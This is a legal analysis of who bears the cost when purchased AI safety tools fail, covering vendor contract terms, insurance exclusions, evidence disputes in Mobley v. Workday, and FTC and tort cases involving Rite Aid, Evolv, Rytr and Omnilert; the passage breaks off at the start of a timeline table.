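*Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an article by Mack for Stanford's CodeX centre, compares AI vendors with online software sellers generally, using data from TermScout, a company that rates how fair technology contracts are. Liability caps are normal across the industry, with 88% of the AI vendors and 81% of the software sellers limiting their own liability. The gap in warranties is wider. Only 17% of the AI contracts promise that the product will match its documentation, against 42% for online software. Without that promise,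 the clinic could find it hard to prove a breach of contract even if the filter missed doses that its manual listed as blocked.

Only 38% of the AI vendors cap what the customer might owe them. At least half limit their own liability but leave the customer's unlimited.

Mack doesn't give the size or dates of the contract sample, or say how TermScout chose it, so the seven-point difference in caps may mean little. The article also gives no typical size for the caps, and it doesn't include the often repeated claim that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability at one month's fees.

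*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) describes its sample much more fully. Newman and Sawicki combined a list of the 50 most visited generative AI websites with a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to track. They collected each tool's terms between January and May 2025, and at least two research assistants read each set. After exclusions, the sample had 86 tools.

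| Term | Tools (of 86) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes or limits warranties | 84 | 97.7% |
| Rules out whole categories of damages | 83 | 96.5% |
| Requires the user to indemnify the provider | 75 | 87.2% |
| Purports to void negligence claims | 73 | 84.9% |
| Caps damages | 72 | 83.7% |
| Cancels promises made outside the contract | 58 | 67.4% |
| Indemnifies the user if output infringes copyright | 2 | 2.3% |

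Of the 72 caps, 41 combine the fees paid with a fixed sum. Adobe Firefly's limit, for example, is the greater of $100 and the last three months' payments. Another 24 use the fees alone, which would make the cap zero for a free tool. The other seven set a fixed sum between $50 and $500.

The ban on certain categories of damages can matter more than the cap. It usually covers "indirect" or "consequential" losses, and a vendor could argue that the money the clinic paid its patients was a consequential loss. If a court agreed, the clinic would not recover even its €120,000. A clause cancelling promises made outside the contract would also stop the clinic from relying on a salesperson's claim that the filter catches nearly every dangerous dose.

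These are mostly terms for ordinary users. Newman and Sawicki left out four business products because their makers rely heavily on private contracts. The clinic might therefore get better terms, but someone harmed by a chatbot they signed up for themselves has accepted the standard terms. American courts increasingly enforce waivers of negligence claims, though it is unclear whether they will enforce the broadest waivers, which disclaim all liability. Newman and Sawicki add that companies often use unenforceable terms, which suggests that the terms discourage people from making claims.

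Narrower studies found similar terms. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, read the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat as of November 2025. None gave any assurance of quality, even to paying customers. Pandit and colleagues argue that such terms may be unfair under EU consumer law, which does not protect a business such as the clinic. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, found that the terms of nine AI coding tools consistently made users responsible for whether the code was correct and safe. Anthropic's consumer terms capped its liability at $100 or the amount paid, whichever was greater.

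### The terms of safety vendors and evaluators

Companies that sell safety work publish similar terms. SafePrompt sells a filter against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Its *Terms of Service* cap its liability at the greater of 12 months' fees or $100, including when an attack "gets through despite using our service".

The *Terms of Service* (2024) of Gray Swan, an AI security company, set a lower liability cap of six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. The warranty concerns service levels, and the only service level in the terms is a commercially reasonable effort to keep the service available. The customer is solely responsible for judging whether the output is accurate. But these terms cover a customer's internal use. A company that wants to build the service into a product for its own customers may need a separate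 agreement, and might negotiate a higher cap there.

Mindgard is an evaluator that attacks its clients' AI systems to find weaknesses. Its *Master Services Agreement* (2026) does not guarantee that Mindgard will find every vulnerability, which is reasonable, since no tester could promise that. But if Mindgard does the work badly, the client's only remedy under the warranty is to have it done again. The agreement also caps Mindgard's total liability at 12 months' fees and disclaims any responsibility for the client's reliance on the results.

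Mindgard's clients generally may not show the results to outsiders without its written consent. The restriction protects confidential information about weaknesses that attackers could use. It also makes it harder for an outsider who loses money to argue, as the lender did in *Ultramares*, that they relied on the evaluator's report.

Model providers' business terms are somewhat better for customers. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. The agreement caps liability at 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

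The last column of the table covers a claim that the clinic's patients bring directly against the supplier.

| Supplier | Cap on its liability to the customer | Promise about performance | Can it pass the patients' claim to the clinic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (model provider) | 12 months' fees | Matches documentation | Yes, if the claim relates to the clinic's own application |
| SafePrompt (safety-tool vendor) | 12 months' fees or $100 | None | Yes, if the claim arises from the clinic's use of the service |
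| Gray Swan (safety-tool vendor) | Six months' fees or $100 | Service levels only | Only if the claim is based on the clinic's negligence, misconduct or unauthorised use |
| Mindgard (evaluator) | 12 months' fees | Reasonable commercial efforts | Probably, if the claim arises from the clinic's use of the service |

### Indemnities that send the cost back to the customer

The last column matters because the clinic may still have to pay when a patient avoids the cap by suing the supplier. Suppose patients collect €10 million from the chatbot's model provider, whose contract resembles OpenAI's. Because the claim relates to the clinic's own application and the cap doesn't apply to indemnities, the provider can ask the clinic to reimburse the whole sum. If the patients sue the clinic instead, it can normally recover no more than a year's fees from the provider, so the clinic bears nearly all of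 the loss either way.

The clinic would have some defences. Courts in both England and the United States tend to read an indemnity narrowly when a company uses it to recover the cost of its own negligence, and may refuse to apply it unless the wording is clear. Colorado's new law voids indemnities of this kind in discrimination cases. The provider could also recover only what the clinic was able to pay, so if the clinic were bankrupt, a provider that had compensated its patients would bear the cost itself.

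Otherwise, the rules that protect injured people from contract terms may not help the clinic. In *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), the driver of a hired excavator negligently killed a man, and the man's widow won damages from the company that had supplied the machine and driver. That company then relied on a clause in the hire contract to recover the cost from the hirer. English law forbids a business to exclude its liability for negligently causing death, but the Court of Appeal upheld the clause because it affected only which company paid the widow's compensation.

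Suppliers also give indemnities, but mostly for intellectual property claims. Under its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI covers business customers if someone claims that a model's output infringes their rights. This indemnity is uncapped, but it doesn't cover claims by a patient harmed by a wrong dose. The same terms state that OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

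The customer also loses this protection if it or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features that OpenAI provides. That gives customers a reason to leave the safeguards on, and it is fair for a company that switches them off to bear more of the risk. A less helpful exception removes the indemnity if the output was modified or combined with products from other companies. A customer could arguably lose its protection by running every answer through another vendor's safety filter.

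### Whether large buyers get better terms

Large companies probably do negotiate better terms, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Newman and Sawicki left out four business products, whose exclusion shows that some suppliers use private contracts but not what those contracts contain. OpenAI's published terms give business customers a warranty and an uncapped copyright indemnity, while only two of the 86 tools in the study offered ordinary users any indemnity of that kind. But small companies can get these standard business terms too, and the improvement doesn't extend to physical injury.

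Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) reports that terms specific to AI rarely appeared in more than 670 negotiated technology service and development agreements, all publicly filed and signed since the start of 2023. American companies generally have to file only contracts that are important to their business, so these are likely to be large deals between well-advised parties. The contracts may still have high liability caps that apply to any failure, whether or not AI was involved. Even so, the search provides little evidence that large buyers are bargaining closely over AI failures.

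The law firm Honigman is more optimistic about buyers' power, claiming in *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts* that business customers have more leverage than vendors usually admit, but it offers no data. It advises customers to insist on specific accuracy thresholds and to make sure that a ban on consequential damages doesn't cover claims by outsiders harmed by the AI's output. The second change would keep the vendor from arguing that the ban covers the clinic's payments to patients, but it would not raise the cap.

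A clinic that pays €120,000 a year also has limited bargaining power. The liability cap would have to be 50 times larger to make extra testing worthwhile for the vendor, and few vendors would agree to that for one customer.

### Insurance for AI losses

Bargaining power is one reason vendors get low caps. Another is that a single fault can harm many clients at once. Suppose the vendor sells the same filter to 50 clinics, each paying €120,000 a year, for a total of €6 million. If a faulty update harmed patients at all 50 and each clinic lost €10 million, the losses would total €500 million. Even with each contract capped at a year's fees, the vendor would owe €6 million, its entire revenue for the year. It could safely accept a much higher cap only if an insurer took on most of the risk.

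Some insurers are withdrawing cover for that risk. According to Honigman, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions in 2025 for 2026 general liability policies. They remove cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms "arising out of generative artificial intelligence". The definition includes nearly any system that can produce text, images, audio, video or code. Several large insurers have adopted these exclusions or similar ones. If the clinic were American and had such a policy, its insurer would have strong grounds to reject a claim over the chatbot's dosing advice.

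Other common policies may not fill the gap:

- **Technology errors and omissions** insurance covers technology companies when their products or services fail. It often excludes losses from an AI system's made-up answers, so the filter vendor may have no cover for its mistakes. The clinic's own policy of this kind, if it had one, probably wouldn't pay either, because the clinic uses technology but doesn't sell it.
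- **Professional liability** insurance, such as medical malpractice cover, may exclude claims that arise from relying on another company's AI.
- **Cyber** insurance is mainly for data breaches and attacks on networks.

Honigman concludes that the vendor's indemnity is often the deployer's only source of recovery, and may have no insurance behind it. Asking the vendor for a certificate of insurance isn't enough, because the policy may exclude AI, and being named on it as an additional insured doesn't remove that exclusion.

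Honigman cites early reports that one in five commercial insurers had an AI-related loss in 2025, and that policies fully covered only about half of those losses. The figures don't show how large the losses were or how many involved safety tools.

If the clinic is insured, patients are more likely to be compensated, but this doesn't make the vendor more likely to pay. An insurer that compensates them normally takes over the clinic's claim against the vendor, subject to the same cap. Insurers might refuse to cover clinics that use poorly tested filters, or charge them more, which would give vendors some reason to improve if insurers can tell good filters from bad ones.

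Some insurers now sell separate AI policies, though Honigman notes that few companies have bought them. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched one, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Before the dosing filter could be insured on that basis, the insurer and the clinic would have to agree on how many dangerous answers it could be expected to miss.

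## Whether a person harmed can prove the vendor's fault

The clinic's patients can sue the filter vendor directly, regardless of its contract with the clinic, but the vendor and the clinic hold nearly all the evidence the patients would need. *Mobley v. Workday*, which has been before a federal court in San Francisco since 2023, is the best guide to how such a claim might go. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. The people suing it allege that its AI screening features discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies this, and no court has yet found any discrimination.

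Workday sells hiring software rather than safety tools, but the case raises the same difficulty. The applicants have no contract with Workday, which supplied its software to the employers that rejected them. Much of the evidence they want is Workday's tests for bias, which are a form of safety work. The rest is the record of what the software did once customers began using it.

The applicants also have less to prove than the patients would. Their main claim is disparate impact, which means that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage whether or not anyone intended it. They must identify the practice and show that it caused a significant disparity, but they don't have to prove carelessness, as a patient claiming negligence would. However, a patient could show that the filter had failed from a single conversation that ended in a wrong dose, without needing statistics.

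### Workday as its customers' agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and been hired for none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, not software vendors.

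In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss part of the case. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) relies on the wording of the employment discrimination statutes, which define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers have handed it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates, even if software does the work instead of a person.

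At the hearing, Lin had described a hypothetical case to Workday's lawyer. A vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the vendor were exempt, it appeared nobody would be liable. She called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address".

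Lin also limited the agency theory. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The same goes for the email service that delivers the rejections. Workday was different because, according to Mobley, its tools recommended some candidates and rejected others.

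Under that distinction, some safety tools would probably be treated like Workday's software and others like the spreadsheet. A bias-correction tool that reorders a shortlist takes part in the decision, but an auditor does not, and neither does a monitoring service that only sends the employer a monthly report on rejection rates. The ruling also depends on the words "any agent" in particular statutes, so it would not help the clinic's patients, who would have to rely on negligence or product liability.

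The ruling was only a partial win for Mobley. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it doesn't find workers for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. He may ask to bring those claims back if he obtains evidence that supports them, which makes access to Workday's files even more important.

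#### California law

In November 2025 the applicants asked to add claims under California's discrimination law, and the court let them. According to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Lin dismissed those claims in March 2026 because the complaint did not connect people living outside California to the state, but let the applicants try again. They then alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters, and in June Lin let the claims proceed.

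Workday had argued that it could be liable under California law only if its customers were. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin rejected this, relying on a 2023 decision of the state's Supreme Court that makes an agent directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. An applicant therefore doesn't have to win a case against an employer first. In July Lin also denied Workday's request for an immediate appeal on a separate question, whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists the ruling).

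### Finding the people the software scored

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. It is open to people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) spells out what that phrase means:

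- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- Workday passed the result to the employer, or rejected the applicant automatically.

Lin applied the spreadsheet distinction here too. Someone whom the software screened only on criteria that the employer chose is outside the group.

Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it had happened, was no reason to leave people uninformed. At this stage she needed little more than plausible allegations. The order's only immediate effect was to let the applicants notify others, and Workday could ask her to break up the group once both sides had gathered evidence.

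Notifying people required knowing which employers had switched the AI on. Workday had bought HiredScore after Mobley sued, and disputed whether its features belonged in the case. In July 2025 Lin held that they did and that Workday must list the customers that had enabled them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Judge orders Workday to supply an exhaustive list of employers* (2025). HR Dive reported an August update under which the list would go to an outside administrator and cover Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with the job posting; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits the vacancy; and Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters.

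More than 15,000 people joined the group. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break it up and to refuse the applicants' separate request for a class action, which would cover people without requiring them to sign up. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them at all. It adds that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the applicants obtained does not record it, and gave no opinion on causation. Lin has not ruled on these arguments and will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

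### What the applicants could and could not see

The applicants have had trouble getting evidence since at least May 2025. They had asked for Workday's internal test data and its customers' records of who applied and the outcome of each application. Workday replied that the tests were privileged, that the customers' records were not its own, and that privacy laws might forbid handing them over. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler asked both sides for fuller arguments in a short order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), and ruled on 29 May 2026.

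#### The bias tests

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a company can't hide an accident by describing it to a lawyer. The applicants argued that test data were such facts and that Workday's lawyers had been giving business rather than legal advice.

Beeler sided with Workday because its lawyers had selected the data for the tests and used the results to advise the company, and only people who needed the material for that purpose could see it. Favro's *AI Governance* explains that Beeler distinguished such data from ordinary facts because the selection might reveal how the lawyers were thinking. It also helped Workday that it had not given the data to a regulator, according to Maatman and colleagues' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias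 Testing*.

The applicants also argued that Workday gave up the privilege by publicising its testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", but Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit was not enough to waive it. A vendor can therefore advertise that it tests for bias and still withhold the results from people who think the tests missed something. Workday did roughly this in June, when it told Reuters that it rigorously tests its products "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups" (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)). If Workday used the results to defend itself in court, it would probably have to disclose them.

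Workday did not claim privilege over an outside audit made for New York City's hiring law. That fits Beeler's reasoning, since employers must publish a summary of such an audit and nobody commissions one mainly for legal advice. But the city's audits cover sex and race, so this one would be little help to the 15,000 people claiming age discrimination.

The ruling may protect less than it seems to. Favro contrasts it with a copyright case against OpenAI, in which a court refused to protect a spreadsheet of AI prompts and answers because it was a business document. If the clinic's vendor tests each version of its filter to decide whether to release that version, the results are probably business documents too. A vendor could send all its testing through its lawyers, but it would have to withhold the results from most of its engineers, who need them to improve the filter.

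#### The customers' data

In American federal courts, a party must hand over documents in its "possession, custody, or control". In May 2025, Lin thought Workday could probably get the applicants' records because it hosted them and its customer contracts allowed access under a court order. A year later, Beeler looked at the same contracts and held that Workday did not control the records. The customers owned them, Workday had promised to keep them confidential, and a customer could go to court to stop a disclosure, so Workday had no legal right to get them on demand.

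Lin sent back the question of whether Workday possessed the records, even if it didn't control them, because they were on its servers. In July 2026 the court decided that Workday did not possess them, because they are in separate, password-protected customer accounts that its contracts forbid it to enter freely (Strydom 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*).

| Evidence | Who holds it | Can the applicants get it from Workday? |
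|---|---|---|
| Bias tests of Candidate Skills Match | Workday | No, privileged |
| Applicants' records and scores | Each employer, in an account on Workday's servers | No |
| List of employers that switched on the AI | Workday | Yes, through an outside administrator |
| Reports to the government on Workday's own workforce | Workday | Yes |
| Audit for New York City's law | Workday | No privilege claimed |

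Beeler ordered Workday to produce the workforce reports because the company uses the same tools to hire its own staff. The reports may show whether Workday knew the tools could produce disparities, but they cover only one of the more than 11,500 organisations that use its software.

### What it takes to ask each employer

The applicants must now subpoena each employer separately for the records. Maatman and colleagues report that some of the companies the applicants approached told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone involved to reach an agreement.

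Collecting records from many employers matters because a moderate bias is hard to detect at any one of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool recommends 30% of applicants under 40 and 25% of those over 40. At an employer with 100 applicants in each group, a gap at least that large would appear more than 40% of the time even if the tool treated both groups alike. Across 100 such employers, with 10,000 applicants in each group, it would almost never appear by chance. A very large employer might have enough applicants by itself, but only a comparison with other employers could show whether the gap came from Workday's model or from that employer's own settings.

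In the November filings, Workday points out that the applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the three features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the AI is harmless, because most job applications fail anyway and a few people's accounts would look much the same whether or not the software had lowered their chances. The comparison is a better argument against assuming that the software caused any particular rejection.

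The applicants' own lawyers may have caused part of the trouble. Law360 reported that in January 2026 Lin said there was evidence they had been "asleep at the wheel" and questioned whether they could handle a class action.

A government agency could collect the data instead, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, told its staff in September 2025 to close all disparate impact investigations (Maatman and colleagues). In June 2026 a federal court in Colorado also refused to enforce the commission's subpoenas for a vendor's applicant screening data, because the data had no connection with the complaint under investigation (Seyfarth Shaw's *No Connection, No Enforcement*).

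The rulings also mean that an employer sued by a rejected applicant can't count on Workday's tests to show that the screening was fair, since Workday can keep them privileged. Strydom concludes that employers need their own evidence, including a record of which features they switched on and why. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises them to negotiate rights to their applicants' scores and the vendor's test results before they sign a contract. The clinic would be wise to do the same with its filter vendor, if it has the bargaining power.

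### How little each company sees

*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) explains that when several companies together produce an AI system, each can usually see only the companies near it in the chain. The paper calls the limit of that view the "accountability horizon". A company can't check what happens beyond it, and an outside investigator may be unable to follow the chain past it either.

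In *Mobley*, Workday knows how its tools work but says it doesn't know how they treat applicants of different ages across its customers. Each employer can see what happened to its own applicants but not how the model reached its scores. An applicant sees a rejection email and usually can't tell whether any AI was involved.

The evidence rulings suggest that companies can also choose how much information they can access. Workday told the court in 2025 that it can look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the customer agrees, so part of the obstacle is the contract, not the technology. Its lawyers also decided who would see the bias tests. Companies may have good reasons for these arrangements, but injured people still lose evidence.

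### Why vendors want to keep it this way

The case for privilege is that companies will look harder for faults if they can discuss their findings with a lawyer in private. Without privilege, a cautious vendor might test less, or not at all, and people would be no safer. Bussing, an employment lawyer, advises companies to monitor their hiring results and involve a lawyer who can help protect the information.

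This argument is strongest for tests that a company wouldn't otherwise run. It is weaker for tests that any competent vendor must run to sell a working product, and weakest when the vendor cites the tests in its marketing.

Vendors also have sound reasons to separate customers' data. Many customers compete with one another and don't want a shared supplier searching through their records. A vendor that pooled applicants' records to study them without its customers' instructions could be breaking European privacy law. Separate accounts also limit what a thief can take in one attack. HR Dive reported in August 2025 that attackers had reached Workday support tickets containing customer data.

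### Possible remedies

Lawmakers could require vendors to run a standard test and publish the results, as New York City requires employers to do with their audits. Claimants would then have some evidence even if the lawyers' private investigations stayed privileged. The test would help only if it covered the harm in question, and a vendor that knows exactly what the test contains may build its product to pass it.

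Courts could also order disclosure and draw conclusions from a refusal. EU product law already allows this in injury claims, but not in discrimination claims. American employers face a mild version of this. CDF Labor Law warns that if an employer has failed to keep data on adverse impact, a claimant or an agency may be able to infer that adverse impact occurred.

Extending that inference to vendors is harder to justify when the vendor has no right to the data. Supporters could answer that the vendor wrote the contract that denies it the data. Even so, presuming that the software discriminated would be drastic, because a vendor facing up to hundreds of millions of possible claimants might settle even if its software was fair. A narrower presumption would cover only whether the software had scored a particular person. If an employer had switched on the scoring feature, the court would assume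 that the AI had scored everyone who applied there, unless the vendor or the employer showed otherwise. That would answer Workday's complaint that nobody can show whom its AI scored, and the applicants would still have to prove discrimination.

Another option is a court order letting the neutral administrator who was to receive the list of employers also receive their applicants' scores, match them with ages and give both sides the combined results. Competing employers would not see each other's records, and the applicants' lawyers would not need names. The employers would have to cooperate or face subpoenas, and somebody would have to pay for the work.

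Mandatory logs would help in future cases. A useful log would record the features turned on, the version running, the customer's settings, and each person's score. A court needs this information to tell a vendor's AI from a spreadsheet that merely follows the employer's instructions. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but the age claims against Workday go back to September 2020, more than five years before Beeler ruled. Logs of scores alone also wouldn't reveal age discrimination. Someone would have to add applicants' ages, or estimate them from something like graduation year, as Lin suggested.

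For the clinic's dosing filter, a log could be simpler and more decisive. It would need to record the patient's question, the chatbot's answer, whether the filter blocked it, the strictness setting and the filter's version. An expert could then run the same answer through the same version at the vendor's recommended setting. The patients would have good evidence against the vendor if the filter still let the dose through, or against the clinic if the filter blocked it. But somebody would have to store thousands of medical conversations for years and keep them secure.

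## Who answered when a bought-in safety system failed

No court has yet decided whether the software in *Mobley* harmed anyone. The failure is easier to see when a scanner misses a knife or a camera system mistakes a bag of Doritos for a gun, and the dispute is over who is responsible. The cases below are all from the United States and all made the news, so they can't show how often safety systems fail or how often vendors avoid paying.

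### Rite Aid's facial recognition

From 2012 to 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid ran facial recognition in hundreds of stores to catch shoplifters. According to Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*, two outside companies, unnamed in the government's complaint, helped it build a database of "persons of interest". When the software matched a customer to the database, it alerted staff. Most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

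The software produced thousands of false matches. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that the software sometimes flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country, and that false matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. In one case staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

Rite Aid's first facial recognition vendor warned the company in writing that it made "no representations or warranties" about the software's accuracy or reliability, according to a post by the FTC. The vendor also disclaimed responsibility for any false identification. Rite Aid used the software anyway and, the FTC alleged, never asked either vendor whether anyone had tested its accuracy.

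In December 2023 the FTC sued Rite Aid but neither vendor. Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) lists two charges, unfair use of facial recognition and poor protection of customers' data. A practice is unfair under US law if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Rite Aid settled, agreeing not to use facial recognition for security for five years, to delete the images and any algorithms built from them, and to tell outside companies to do the same. It paid no fine, and the settlement gave no compensation to customers whom staff had wrongly stopped.

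The disclaimer probably helped the vendor, because it is hard to accuse a company of breaking a promise about accuracy that it never made. It also made Rite Aid look worse, since the FTC cited it as a reason the chain should have tested the software. Supporters of deployer responsibility would want this result, except that neither vendor lost anything under the settlement.

### Evolv's weapon scanners

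Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners to schools, stadiums and other venues. Unlike Rite Aid's vendor, it made strong claims about its product. The FTC alleged that Evolv deceptively advertised its scanners as able to detect all weapons, and misleadingly claimed that AI made them more accurate and cheaper to run than metal detectors. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* reports that Evolv also advertised a 70% saving in staffing costs. The scanners missed some weapons, including a seven-inch knife then used in a school stabbing, and flagged many harmless items.

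Evolv could have argued that a school had set its scanner wrongly. The FTC's filing, quoted by NBC Chicago, acknowledged that detection "largely depends on the sensitivity level set by the user" and that higher settings cause more false alarms. Blaming the school's settings might help Evolv if an injured student sued over a missed knife, but it was little use against a charge of false advertising, because the FTC didn't have to prove who had caused any particular miss.

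The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) asked a federal court to approve terms that Evolv had already accepted. Evolv had to stop making unsupported claims about its scanners and let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It paid no fine. The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) notes that the FTC brought the case under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling bars the FTC from using that section to recover money for consumers.

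Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that the settlement protected children as well as the schools that had bought the scanners. It may protect children indirectly, because a school that knows a scanner's limits can add other checks. But the terms restrict what Evolv may claim without setting how many knives its scanners must find, and they gave the stabbed student nothing. Evolv's shareholders also sued in 2024 over losses on their shares, alleging that the company had misled investors about the scanners.

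The FTC used the same approach in 2025 against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised the detector as 98% accurate, but the FTC cited testing in which it was 53% accurate on general text, barely better than chance. Workado had to stop making claims it couldn't support.

### Giving other companies the means to deceive

Evolv made its claims to its own customers, but US consumer law can also hold a supplier liable when its customers mislead others. In *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), a manufacturer sold shops underwear with labels such as "natural wool", although much of it was partly cotton. The shops knew what the labels meant in the trade, but shoppers didn't. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had broken the law by giving shops the means to mislead shoppers. Lawyers call this "means and instrumentalities" liability.

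The FTC has applied the same idea to unfair practices. In 2012 it brought charges against the software company DesignerWare for supplying computer rental stores with a program that could secretly log customers' typing and photograph them through their webcams, and the company settled.

The doctrine could matter to the clinic's filter vendor. Suppose the vendor gives the clinic a leaflet falsely claiming that the filter blocks 99.9% of unsafe doses, and the clinic repeats the figure to patients. The vendor has done much the same as the underwear maker, even if it never spoke to a patient. An evaluator that issued a false certificate for the clinic's home page might be in the same position.

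The FTC pushed the doctrine further in September 2024, in a case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for writing customer reviews. The FTC alleged that a user could type in a few words and receive a detailed review containing claims the user had never supplied, and that Rytr was therefore giving customers the means to post fake reviews. Two of the five commissioners, Ferguson and Holyoak, dissented. The final order, approved that December, banned Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews.

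On 22 December 2025 the FTC, which Ferguson now chaired, reopened the case and set the order aside. It concluded that the complaint had not shown a violation of the FTC Act and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. It reasoned that a tool isn't unlawful merely because customers could use it to deceive people.

That reasoning leaves the *Winsted* rule about false labels largely intact and doesn't affect direct cases like Evolv's. It does make the FTC much less likely to pursue a vendor whose product has lawful uses but causes harm when a customer uses it carelessly, as Rite Aid did with facial recognition.

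### The gun that Omnilert missed in Nashville

People hurt when a safety system failed have begun to sue the vendor directly. On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then himself. The school's cameras ran software from the Virginia company Omnilert that is designed to detect visible guns and raise an alert. Gizmodo reported that the school district had signed a two-year, $1 million contract for it in 2023. The software didn't detect the gunman's weapon, but it detected the guns of police officers who arrived later.

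Antonyous Henin, whose arm was grazed by a bullet, sued Omnilert in May 2026. He alleges that Omnilert marketed the software as able to detect guns "before a shot is fired", NewsChannel 5 reports. He accuses the company of selling a defective product, failing to warn of its limits and misrepresenting what it could do. He also accuses System Integrations, the local company that installed the software, of negligence in configuring, testing and maintaining it. Henin didn't sue the school district. Tennessee limits damages against local public bodies, which may be one reason to pursue private suppliers.

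The parties disagree about why the system missed the gun, which will affect who is liable. The district said the gunman was too far from the cameras, Musa reported for CNN, while Omnilert's chief executive said the gun wasn't visible. Omnilert later told WPLN News that its software "did not malfunction in any way" and that no camera had been pointing at the shooting. If the cameras were in the wrong places, the installer or the district may be at fault. If the software can't recognise a handgun at ordinary cafeteria distances, Omnilert should arguably have told the school.

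Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026), by the lawyer Timothy Pastore, suggests that the failure-to-warn claim may matter most. Omnilert could lose on it even if the software worked as designed.

Henin still faces several obstacles:

- **Evidence from the website.** The complaint alleges that after the shooting Omnilert removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website and added a warning about false alerts. Courts generally don't accept later safety improvements as proof of fault, because companies might otherwise avoid making them. Pastore regards it as an open question whether the rule covers these edits.
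- **Reliance.** The district bought the software, so Henin may have to argue that its reliance on Omnilert's promises is enough, as someone hurt after a careless certification would.
- **Triple damages.** The suit seeks these under Tennessee's consumer protection act, which requires a loss of money or property. That may exclude much of the harm from a gunshot wound.
- **Timing.** Even a correct alert prevents nothing if it comes too late. Omnilert's staff check alerts before passing them on, so Henin must show that the gun was visible long enough for someone to act.

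No court has yet ruled on whether either company is liable.

### Omnilert's false alarm in Baltimore County

Baltimore County's public schools have a three-year, $2.6 million contract with Omnilert. On 20 October 2025 the software flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen, who was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Staff at Omnilert reviewed the images and passed on the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published a timeline:

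| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
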